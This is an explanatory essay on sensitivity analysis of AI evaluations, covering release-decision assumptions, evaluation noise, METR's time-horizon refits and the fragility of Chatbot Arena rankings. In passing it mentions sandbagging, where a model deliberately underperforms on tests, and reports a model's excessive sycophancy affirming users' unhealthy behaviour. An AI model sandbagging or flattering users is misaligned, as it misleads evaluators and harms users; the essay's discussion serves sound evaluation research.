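# Sensitivity Analysis of AI Evaluations: Finding the Assumptions That Decide the Conclusion

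## What an evaluation assumes, and what it means for a conclusion to depend on it

An evaluation of an AI system is a test or study of the system or its effects, meant to support a conclusion. Developers use evaluations to decide whether to release a model, regulators to check those decisions, and researchers to compare models. Concluding from a test's scores that a system is safe enough to release requires further claims that the test's data do not establish. These claims are the evaluation's assumptions. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the conclusion changes when the assumptions change. The practice comes from mathematical modelling, where engineers and environmental scientists use it to find which uncertain inputs most affect a prediction.

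Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot, but only if it gives usable help with at most 1% of the requests that its rules prohibit. Testers send it 5,000 such requests and get usable help 10 times, a failure rate of 0.2%. The company concludes that the chatbot is well within the limit. That conclusion depends on many assumptions that nobody tested.

### From scores to a conclusion

Jo and Wilson (2025) point out in *Position* that even a plain accuracy figure is an inference, because treating it as evidence of ability presupposes some theory of what being able to do the task means. Safety evaluations involve a longer chain of inferences. In the usual workflow, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe it in *Declare and Justify*, evaluators work out how a system could cause harm, design proxy tasks for those routes to harm, and try to get the model to do the tasks. If it can, the developer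 holds back release or further training. The argument for safety is that the evaluators could not get the model to do the tasks, so the model probably lacks the dangerous ability, so the developer can release it. Both of these inferences need support from outside the test.

Assumptions enter at six places:

1. The evaluators chose the right threat or use. If the main danger lies somewhere other than prohibited requests, the 0.2% answers the wrong question. In April 2025 OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed excessive sycophancy in its model GPT-4o, which went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).
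2. The tasks are good stand-ins. For a safety argument this means that a system which fails the proxy task must also fail the real one. An unanticipated route around the proxy breaks the argument.
3. The testers drew out the system's full ability. This work, called elicitation, includes better prompts, tools, more computing time and extra training. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.
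4. The grading is right. Someone, or some program, decided which 10 replies counted as usable help.
5. The statistical model fits the data. An ordinary error bar treats the 5,000 requests as independent. If they are really 50 requests, each reworded 100 times, they may carry far less information.
6. The test resembles real use. Real users hold longer conversations, try again, and want things the testers never thought of.

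Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concentrate on threats, proxy tasks and elicitation, and they think the difficulty depends heavily on whether a human or the AI system does the harm. For human misuse, evaluators can in principle match what malicious people would know and try. They can also give themselves an advantage, for example by testing a version without safety training while the public gets only monitored access. For a system acting on its own, evaluators have no human baseline to match, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify assuming full elicitation.

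Forecasting future models is harder still. Evaluators look for precursor abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. The same concerns about threats, proxies and elicitation apply, and Barnett and Thiergart add four more assumptions: that the precursors are necessary for the dangerous abilities, that they appear enough training compute earlier for someone to notice, that evaluators track everything that raises capability, and that their forecasts are accurate. They propose that regulation require developers to publish their assumptions, justify each one and submit the justifications to outside experts, and that development stop if the justifications are inadequate.

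### What later rules and practice took up

Part of this has since entered European regulation. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which applies to the most advanced models, commits signatories to a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and other uncertainties. They must report the foreseeable conditions under which their case for acceptable risk would no longer hold, and explain their assumptions about how people would use the model. They must also match elicitation to the abilities of the relevant misuse actors and the expected context of use, and, with some exceptions, involve independent external evaluators. The glossary mentions re-running evaluations while "varying individual parts" as one possible way to show that a result is sound, which is close to a sensitivity analysis but optional. None of these provisions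 requires developers to list every assumption behind an evaluation or to measure how much each one affects the verdict.

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as an adequate way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The page lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and says xAI signed only the safety chapter. Enforcement powers over the underlying rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

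Outsiders have begun to check what developers disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the elicitation methods that eight developers report with the Code's standard. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), assessors gave one developer 10% for stating the assumptions behind its assurance processes, and suggested that it at least state what it assumes about sandbagging. Jo and Wilson offer an Evaluation Card on which researchers can record and defend their modelling decisions.

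A developer could use a list or card to declare thirty assumptions, justify all of them moderately well, and still leave the reader not knowing which two the conclusion depends on.

### Noise, and what more data cannot fix

Chance also moves scores, and statisticians have good tools for that. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds. Sampling error, or data noise, arises because the evaluators happened to draw these questions and not others. Run-to-run noise, or prediction noise, arises because a language model gives different answers to the same question. The variances add:

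total variance = data variance + prediction variance

With N questions and K answers to each, the variance of the average score is therefore (data variance + prediction variance / K) / N. Adding questions shrinks both parts, while adding answers per question shrinks only the prediction part. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points before the gap is statistically significant. Comparing them question by question and averaging repeated answers reduces the required gap to between 2 and 4 points.

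Run-to-run noise also provides the baseline for judging changes in a sensitivity analysis. A specification is one complete set of choices for running and analysing an evaluation, and the noise floor is how much the result varies when evaluators rerun the same specification. If switching graders changes the score by less than the noise floor, the change is not evidence that the score depends on the grader.

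An error caused by a wrong assumption does not shrink as the sample grows. With 10 failures in 5,000 requests, a 95% interval for the chatbot's failure rate runs from roughly 0.10% to 0.37%. If the grader misses a third of the real failures, the true rate is 0.3%, which is still inside the interval. With ten times as much data and 100 failures in 50,000 requests, the interval narrows to about 0.16% to 0.24% and no longer contains the true rate. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, finds this pattern in real data. Ordinary 95% intervals that ignore the choice of judge (a language model that grades another system's output) and of prompt contain the true value less often as the sample grows.

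Whether something is an assumption or a source of noise can depend on how the evaluation is designed. An evaluator who uses one prompt wording assumes that the wording does not matter. If the evaluator instead draws fifty wordings at random, the choice of wording becomes a source of noise, which more wordings will average out. An evaluator cannot do the same for a threat that is missing from the list.

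### Three senses of "matters most"

People who ask which assumption matters most may want to know different things. *Mind the Assumptions* (Borgonovo, 2022) sorts sensitivity analyses by their goals, which yields three senses of importance.

An assumption can matter in three senses. It can cause the largest change in the result. The analyst tests this by varying each assumption across its plausible range and recording how much the result changes, often in a bar chart called a tornado diagram. It can also contribute the largest share of the uncertainty, which depends on how likely each departure from the assumption is as well as how big. Variance-based indices are the usual measure of this share. Finally, an assumption can reverse the decision, meaning that some plausible version of it turns a pass into a fail.

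These can differ completely. Suppose a different system has a measured failure rate of 0.8% against the same 1% limit. Three independent assumptions are in doubt, and their effects add. All the figures are invented.

| Assumption in doubt | Possible change in the rate | Chance of it | Resulting rate | Share of variance | Reverses the pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grader counts only real failures | down 0.5 points | 5% | 0.3% | 30% | No |
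| The mix of tasks matches real use | up or down 0.15 points | 50% each way | 0.95% or 0.65% | 56% | No |
| Elicitation was adequate | up 0.25 points | 10% | 1.05% | 14% | Yes |

Changing the grader shifts the estimate most, and the task mix contributes most of the uncertainty. Elicitation contributes the least variance of the three, but it is the only one that can reverse the decision by itself. Someone who wants a more precise estimate should therefore study the task mix, while whoever has to sign the release should worry about elicitation first.

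The last column depends on the limit. If the limit were lowered to 0.9%, the task mix could reverse the decision too. The column also leaves out probability, so a one-in-a-million reversal would get the same "Yes" as a likely one. Value-of-information methods fix this by weighing both the chance of a reversal and what is at stake.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Most people start a sensitivity analysis by changing one assumption at a time, as in the table. Suppose the chatbot's true failure rate could be up to 4 times the measured 0.2% because of imperfect elicitation, and that the shift from test requests to real ones could also multiply it by up to 4. An analyst who changes only the elicitation assumption gets 0.2% × 4 = 0.8%, which passes. Changing only the assumption about the shift to real requests also gives 0.8%, so the analyst reports that the conclusion is robust to both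 assumptions. But if both change together, the rate is 0.2% × 4 × 4 = 3.2%, more than three times the limit.

Part of the problem is interaction, which means that changing two factors together has a different effect from the sum of changing each alone. Each multiplier alone adds 0.6 points, so simple addition would predict 1.4%, and the rest of the increase comes from compounding. But 1.4% would also fail, so an analyst who checks the verdict after each single change and never adds the changes up would miss the failure even if there were no interaction.

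The chatbot can break the limit even when neither assumption is at its worst, although the one-at-a-time analysis found no failures. It does so whenever the product of the two multipliers is above 5, for example when each is about 2.24. If the multipliers are independent and every value between 1 and 4 is equally likely, this happens about 58% of the time. If they are instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that a value between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between 2 and 4, it happens about 35% of the time.

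Changing one assumption at a time can leave most combinations of assumptions untested. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) show this in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, using a geometric argument from Saltelli and Annoni's *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). If three assumptions are the dimensions of a cube, with the analyst's preferred values at the centre, changing one at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. All the tested points therefore lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, which fills about half of it. With ten assumptions, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space, so over 99.75% of the combinations are unexplored. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 42% failed to explore the space properly.

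Leaving combinations of assumptions untested is harmless if the assumptions don't interact. In a linear model, each assumption has the same effect whatever the values of the others, so an analyst can measure sensitivity fully by changing one assumption at a time and adding up the effects. This doesn't work when failure rates multiply, because the effect of each rate then depends on the others. Measures averaged over the whole space of assumptions can also hide interactions. Borgonovo works through a formula for how much stock a firm should order, in which interactions account for only about 1% of the variance. Yet raising monthly demand from the bottom to the top of its range adds about 121 units to the order, and raising the setup cost adds about 81. Raising both adds about 271, more than the two separate effects combined, which matters to a firm whose warehouse holds 350 units.

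Analysts keep varying one assumption at a time because it makes a change in the result easy to attribute, and because they trust their baseline and do not like to stray far from it. The 2017 preprint of *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* adds another reason, which it credits to the economist Edward Leamer: an honest analysis may give a range so wide that the client does not want to see it. Varying one assumption at a time also takes fewer runs. For ten assumptions with two settings each, it takes 11, while testing every combination takes 1,024, though designs that sample the combinations need far fewer than that.

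A defender of the company has a stronger objection than cost, which is that the two factors of 4 may overlap. Real use may raise the failure rate because real users prompt more skilfully than the testers did, in which case multiplying the factors counts some of the same effect twice. This is a fair objection, and the only way to settle it is to establish what each multiplier stands for. But it doesn't support the 0.8% figure, which assumes that one of the two problems is absent whenever the other is present.

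### Ways of testing the dependence

Evaluators can vary assumptions in several ways, at very different prices.

- METR, an independent evaluator, estimates time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time, and refitting its existing data shows how much of an estimate comes from the statistical model.
- On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, removing a few votes shows how many it takes to change the ranking.
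- Rerunning a deception audit under every reasonable set of choices brings in the combinations that single changes leave out.
- For benchmarks graded by language models, splitting the error by source tells an evaluator whether to pay for more questions, more judges or more prompt wordings.
- In trials of AI tools with software developers, where some biases leave no trace in the data, analysts can still work out how large a hidden bias would have to be to reverse the result.
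- Models of cyberattack risk chain many uncertain estimates together, and a joint analysis finds the ones that contribute most to the spread of the answer.
- A few samples of real use can test the assumption that an alignment result carries over from the laboratory.
- Before paying for another evaluation, a decision-maker can compare its cost with how much it should improve the decision.

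## METR's time horizons: refitting the same data under different statistical models

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An AI model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The model usually finishes well before the person would. Its chance of success can also differ between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

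In March 2026, METR's longest time horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That month, Alexander Barry refitted the runs behind such figures under other statistical assumptions in a research note for METR. Refitting requires no new model runs, so it takes less work than almost any other kind of sensitivity analysis.

### From runs to a horizon

The task suite has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. The tasks take humans anywhere from about one second to more than 20 hours, but none takes over 30. Most come from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. Where it has no usable timings, it uses an expert's estimate. Each AI model typically attempts each task eight times, and each attempt either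 passes or fails.

METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. With that slope, the predicted success rate is 98% on a one-minute task, 81% on a one-hour task and 37% on a thirty-hour task.

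METR fits the curve by choosing the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It weights each task in proportion to 1/√(family size), so a family of 16 tasks has 4 times the influence of a single-task family rather than 16 times. METR computes error bars with a bootstrap, which imitates a fresh sample by drawing from the old one with replacement. In each round, METR draws families, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve.

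*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the resulting 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is so high because the model solved most of METR's tasks. Some resampled suites contain very few failures on long tasks, which leaves little data to keep the fitted curve from crossing 50% success far beyond the length of the longest task.

Although the interval is wide, it still depends on several assumptions. Every resample uses the same formula and the same recorded human times, and draws from the task families that METR happened to build.

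### What moved the estimate

Barry's note followed the discovery of a plain mistake in METR's code. Until 3 March 2026, the code penalized steep slopes, a form of regularization, which keeps fitted parameters from becoming extreme. The penalty made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model's 50% point lies near the long end of the suite, where a flatter curve stays higher and crosses 50% later, so the penalty inflated recent models' horizons. Removing it cut them by up to 20%.

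If one unnoticed setting could do that, others might too. These are the changes that Barry tried or considered, with their effect on the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 or of recent models generally:

| Assumption in doubt | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| The suite contains a fair selection of tasks | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Public tasks are as good a test as private ones | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 without them, usually within 5–10% for others |
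| The recorded human times are exact | Perhaps 25–40% lower, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |
| Success follows a logistic curve with a separate slope for each model | Up to 35% lower |
| The slope penalty is harmless | Up to 20% lower without it |
| Tasks longer than 8 hours really take that long | 10–15% lower if all of them count as 8 hours |
| Large families should count for less per task | Under 10% |

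Nearly every change lowers the estimate for recent models, but few move it outside the published interval. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and the bootstrap already covers part of that uncertainty.

That coverage assumes that new tasks would resemble the old ones. In January 2026, METR moved from its first suite to the larger version 1.1, which tested this assumption. METR (2026) reports that the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

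The estimate also depends, to a lesser degree, on whether public tasks are included. Excluding the 34 tasks with public descriptions and solutions lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The model could have seen the answers in training, although Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation.

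Almost all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a group of just five tasks about optimising machine-learning code. On one of them Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did, and on another the success rate went from 25% to 100%. Opus 4.6 is good at optimisation work generally, so Barry takes the scores as real and the drop as a sign of how much a few tasks can matter. (Removing influential data points on purpose is a method of its own, and the Chatbot Arena case uses it.)

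### Why failures on very short tasks change the estimate for long ones

Barry also changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved its record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

The cause is the way the fit scores errors. The loss for each outcome is the negative logarithm of the probability the curve gave it. A failure adds 0.69 to the total loss if the curve predicted a 50% chance of success, and 6.9, ten times as much, if it predicted 99.9%. AI models occasionally fail trivial tasks, and a steep curve, which predicts almost certain success on them, incurs a large loss each time. Minimizing the total loss therefore produces a flatter curve.

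A flatter curve gives lower success rates on short tasks. Because it must still fit the results for medium-length tasks, it gives higher rates on long ones, and the suite has no tasks over 30 hours whose results could lower them. The 50% horizon therefore gets longer and the 80% horizon gets shorter. Removing the failures on short tasks almost doubled Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, to over 2 hours, and shortened its 50% horizon.

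Several changes make the curve less sensitive to easy tasks. Barry tried a version that caps predicted success at 99.5%, reasoning that people also make mistakes on trivial tasks about once in 100 or 200 attempts. Another version minimises squared error, which penalises a confident wrong prediction at most four times as heavily as a 50% prediction. A third uses one slope for all models. Some versions drop the formula, and one of these averages the success rates on all tasks within a factor of two in length.

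For Opus 4.6, estimates from reasonable alternative statistical models differ by about 1.5-fold for the 50% horizon and 2-fold for the 80% horizon. Estimates for most other AI models vary less because their horizons are further below the longest tasks in the suite.

### Better models and merely different ones

Adding bad models can widen such a range. Barry himself warns that some of these fits may be poorly configured, because the aim was to show the variety of possible answers. A sensitivity analysis needs a way to decide which alternatives to include.

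Barry used leave-one-family-out validation. It goes like this:

1. Pick an AI model and a task family, and remove all of that model's attempts at tasks in the family.
2. Fit the curve to what is left.
3. Use the curve to predict how often the model succeeds on each removed task.
4. Compare the predictions with the real results, repeat for every family, and average the errors.

Removing one task at a time would make the test too easy, because tasks similar to the removed one would stay in the data. A curve that fits quirks in its data predicts the removed tasks poorly, even if it closely matches the points it was fitted to.

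The version with a single slope for all AI models predicted best on both of Barry's error measures. Estimating a separate slope for each model adds noise that outweighs the benefit. METR's own curve came close behind, as did the version with a ceiling, a Weibull curve (used to model survival times) and a smoothed local average.

Barry's figures imply that the single-slope version gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, compared with about 11 hours 10 minutes for the Weibull curve and 12 hours for METR's. The single-slope version has the best support, but not by enough to rule out the others. The test is also limited for strong models because it averages errors over the whole suite, and only a small part of the suite provides much information about where a strong model crosses 50%.

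Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, took the single-slope version as their baseline and tried to improve on it. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. They replaced the line with a flexible curve, shared by all 26 AI models in the data. The fitted curve is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, meaning that longer tasks in that range are hardly any harder for AI.

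So equal multiples on METR's chart can represent very different amounts of progress. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian also used a more demanding test. They split the families into five groups, predicted each group from the other four, and scored the predictions in 12 ways. Some of these scores depend only on which side of the estimated horizon each task falls, so they test the horizon estimates directly. The new fits had better point estimates than the baseline on all 12 scores. Barry had also tried flexible curves, without success, probably because each AI model got its own curve and there was too little data to fit each one well.

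The improvement is concentrated in models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and some of their new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The fits nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the flat stretch has little effect on the estimate for Opus 4.6. However, difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than 30 hours, and another flat stretch there would make modest progress by future models look dramatic.

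The alternative statistical model also gives each AI an ability score that isn't converted into minutes. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability on these tasks, even where its figures in minutes are misleading.

### Noisy human times

Barry is least certain about how long the tasks take humans, which METR treats as known exactly when fitting its curve. Barry looked at how much times varied when several people finished the same task, and compared METR's early estimates with later timings where both existed. About 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of 3 of the true value, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of 4. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks rely on an expert's estimate.

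This noise does not cancel out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many that someone happened to do slowly or whose length an expert overestimated. If a model solves a task recorded as 20 hours that really takes 9, its estimated horizon will be too long.

To estimate the size of the effect, Barry used a method called SIMEX, short for simulation and extrapolation. Nobody can remove the noise from the data, but it is easy to add more and watch what happens:

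1. Estimate the existing noise. On a natural-log scale Barry put the standard deviation at 1.05 for an expert's estimate and 0.78/√n for the average of n timings.
2. Add further random noise with λ times that variance, making 200 noisy datasets for each value of λ, and refit the horizon on every one.
3. Fit a curve to the relation between λ and the horizon. Barry used horizon = observed horizon × exp(bλ).
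4. Follow the curve back to λ = −1, where the total noise would be zero, and read off the horizon.

Removing the noise cuts the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. Conversely, adding as much noise as the data already contain raises the horizon by a little over half on average. Across the curves and task sets that Barry tried, the cut was between about 25% and 40%, except in the single-slope version, where the horizon barely changed.

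Barry warns against relying on these numbers. The simulations cover only positive values of λ, but the answer is at a negative value, so it depends on the trend continuing where there is no data. The results also varied widely around the average. The 95% range for the effect of one extra dose of noise ran from no change to a 150% increase in the horizon. The local-average method sometimes failed to produce a horizon because the noisy data had no point where success fell to 50%.

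*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) raises a further doubt about SIMEX, which assumes that the recorded time is the true time plus an error. If an expert instead sorts tasks into rough classes and writes "8 hours" for every task in one class, the true times scatter around the recorded one, which statisticians call Berkson error. Adding noise makes the SIMEX curve rise with either kind of error, so a rising curve cannot show which kind is present. With Berkson error, following the curve back corrects too much, by 5.5% to 10% in Zhao's examples.

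After the noise correction, the four formulas Barry tested agree much better, all giving estimates between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. Some of the dispute over curve shapes was apparently about how to handle noisy times.

Barry also applied the correction and the private-task restriction together, a combination that one-at-a-time analysis misses. The horizon falls to between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. If the two effects on METR's own curve were independent, it would fall to about 4 hours 36 minutes, so the effects overlap somewhat.

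Whether these differences matter depends on how the estimate is used. Suppose a safety rule applied to any model with a horizon above 8 hours. Opus 4.6 would be covered under METR's headline estimate but exempt if METR counted only private tasks. If the threshold were 4 hours, the model would be covered under all of these refits.

### What the curve cannot show, however good the data

Even a perfect measurement of METR's curve would leave some questions open, including whether an AI model becomes more or less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Statisticians call the chance of failing at the next moment, given success so far, the hazard. If the hazard falls over time, a model that gets through the first hours of a long project has a good chance of finishing it. Several analysts have fitted survival curves to METR's data and concluded that the hazard falls.

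Zhao proves that the curve cannot support this conclusion. For example, a model might face two equally common kinds of task, failing at a steady rate of 1 per hour on one kind and 0.1 per hour on the other. Averaged over both kinds, the failure rate is about 0.45 per hour in the first hour. By the tenth hour, nearly all the attempts that haven't yet failed are at the easier kind, so the average rate is down to 0.10. It has fallen by more than three quarters, even though the rate on each task stayed constant.

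In Zhao's model, any METR curve with a slope below 1 is compatible with falling, constant or rising hazards within tasks. The slope for Opus 4.6 is about 0.6, so testing it on more tasks would make the curve more precise without showing which of the three is correct.

Repeated runs of the same task help show how much a model's success depends on the task and how much on chance. Suppose a model succeeds half the time across a set of tasks. If it always solves some tasks and never solves the others, two runs of the same task will both succeed 50% of the time. If all the tasks are equally hard, both will succeed only 25% of the time. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that all the runs gave the same result in 83% of model–task pairs, whereas independent runs would have done so in about 60%.

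Zhao finds no evidence from this kind of agreement that the hazard falls for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the results are evidence against a falling hazard. That conclusion rests on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, such as that repeated runs are independent and that long tasks involve the same kind of work as short ones. In the newer data, it also depends on the human completion times. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on, the result disappeared for all ten of the strongest models.

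METR estimates the speed of progress with a second fit, of time horizons against release dates. It uses an exponential, which is a straight line on its logarithmic chart. Critics similarly object that this line can't be distinguished from a curve using the version 1.1 data. Steady exponential growth, two kinds of accelerating growth and growth that levels off all fit models up to GPT-5.2 about equally well, but they give very different forecasts.

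METR replies that the record is longer than that. It says an exponential fits models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend. It also sees no sign of the slowdown that a levelling-off curve would need, and notes that fitting such a curve to its early part gives very unstable estimates of where it levels off. This rules out the extreme shapes but does little to rule out mild acceleration. When the critics' curves were refitted with the data back to 2019, they still came out close together.

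The difference matters a lot for forecasts. METR's Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, points to the AI Futures Project's well-known forecasting model, where one parameter sets how quickly growth accelerates. Changing that parameter can move the arrival of AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

### What the ranking implied for new work

The three biggest doubts require very different work to address. Switching to a single shared slope takes an analyst some time and needs no new data. Addressing doubts about the human times requires timing more people on the tasks. The choice of tasks, which Barry ranks first, calls for new tasks, especially long ones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors 8 hours or less. By May, METR was warning that its suite gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours.

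METR hasn't published what it costs to build tasks and time people on them, but Kwa calls both "super expensive" and says the team did the least work that would give a sufficiently sound result. The people METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average, and having four of them do a 20-hour task takes 80 hours of paid work, not counting time spent by anyone who gives up.

Barry's noise figures suggest that METR would gain more by using those hours to time many long tasks once or twice than to time a few thoroughly. Replacing an expert's estimate with one real timing cuts the variance of the log time from 1.10 to 0.61. A second timing brings it to 0.30, a third to 0.20 and a fourth to 0.15, so the first removes about ten times as much variance as the fourth. According to Kwa, most of the longer tasks have no timings.

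Extra timings reduce random error, but not errors from the conventions that METR applies to every task, such as whom it hires and how it treats failed attempts. METR leaves failures out because people often fail for irrelevant reasons, but someone who gives up after ten hours still provides some evidence that the task takes longer than that. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, took failed attempts into account and got horizons 28% to 47% higher, one of the few corrections that raise them. Lengthening or shortening every human time by the typical difference between two people changed horizons by a factor of 2.3.

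The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor raises every point on the chart by the same amount, so the slope doesn't change. Kwa has always considered the slope the more important result. The human times matter much more for judging whether a particular model can do a day's work than for judging how fast AI is improving. But an error that grows with task length would also affect the doubling time. This could have happened if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check.

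In November 2026, METR introduced new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On these tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The update also includes more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. This result matters for the choice of tasks because a suite made only of automatically checkable work would not have shown it.

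The longer tasks should make the assumed shape of the curve matter less for a model like Opus 4.6, because it now fails more tasks and those failures constrain the end of the curve that was poorly constrained before. But errors in the human times could easily matter more. Newsroom America describes the added tasks as "estimated to take humans far longer", and by Barry's figures, estimates are much noisier than measured times. It is not yet clear which effect is larger. A direct test would be to repeat Barry's refits on the new suite for whichever model is then in the lead and see whether the results still differ by 1.5-fold.

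## Chatbot Arena: how few votes decide the ranking

Barry found the few tasks with a large effect on METR's estimate while testing something else, but an analyst can also search for the most influential data on purpose. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this for Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote.

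Chatbot Arena is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models, and votes for the better one or for a tie. Companies use the ranking to market their models, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. Investors valued the business at $1.7 billion in January 2026.

### From votes to a ranking

A plain win rate would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead fits the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors by their pairwise contests. Each language model i gets one score, θᵢ, and the difference between two scores sets the chance that one model beats the other:

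P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a model whose score is 1 higher than its opponent's has a 73% chance. Only the differences between scores affect these chances, so the analyst fixes one model's score at zero. The analyst then chooses the other scores to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Arena counts each win twice and each tie as one win for each model.

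Anyone who picks the top model from the list assumes that its rank doesn't depend on a tiny group of votes. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) introduced a way to test this kind of assumption in economics. The test is useful because studies always have some missing data, and the people a policy affects always differ somewhat from the people sampled. If removing 0.1% of the data reverses a finding, a slightly different population might reverse it too. People who rely on Arena's ranking have the same problem, because their own prompts are not a random sample of Arena's prompts.

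### Finding the votes that matter most

There are too many subsets to test them all. There are over a billion ways to remove 4 data points from a set of 400, so if each analysis took one second, running them all would take more than 33 years. For an Arena dataset of about 57,000 votes, there are more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to remove 0.1% of them, according to MIT News's *Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026).

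Broderick and colleagues use calculus instead. They give every data point a weight of 1, and removing a point means lowering its weight to 0. A point's influence score is the rate at which the result changes with that point's weight, measured when all the weights are 1. If the analyst removes only a small share of the data, the result changes almost linearly with the weights, so the sum of the removed points' scores is a good estimate of their joint effect.

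In the Bradley-Terry model, removing vote n changes the scores by approximately

−H⁻¹ xₙ (yₙ − pₙ)

Here pₙ is the fitted probability that the first model wins, and yₙ is 1 if it won and 0 if it lost. The vector xₙ has a 1 for the first model, a −1 for the second and zeros elsewhere. The matrix H measures how much information all the votes together give about the scores. It grows with the number of votes, so each vote has less influence in a larger dataset.

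Huang and colleagues use these scores to look for a change in the top k models:

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes.
2. Take one model inside the top k and one outside it, starting with the pair whose scores are closest.
3. Calculate how much each vote contributes to the gap between the two.
4. Select the votes whose removal should shrink the gap most, up to a set limit.
5. Remove them, refit the model, and see whether the two have really changed places. If not, go on to the next pair.

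The refit checks any reversal the approximation finds, but the approximation can still miss one. Several votes may have a large effect together even if none looks influential alone, which statisticians call masking, so a ranking that passes the check could still be fragile. The check needs no new votes, and The Decoder reports that checking 50,000 votes takes less than three minutes on a standard laptop.

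### A worked example

Suppose systems A and B have each faced a much weaker system C 1,000 times, but never each other. A won 902 of its votes and B won 900. With C's score fixed at zero, A's score is ln(902/98) = 2.220 and B's is ln(900/100) = 2.197. A leads by 0.022, so it should beat B 50.6% of the time.

The fitted model gives B a 90% chance of winning each vote against C. A win for B therefore differs from the prediction by 0.1, and a loss by 0.9. B's entry in H is 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 90. Removing one of B's wins lowers its score by 0.1/90, or about 0.001, while removing one of its losses raises the score by 0.9/90 = 0.010. Removing three losses should raise B's score by 0.030, enough to overtake A.

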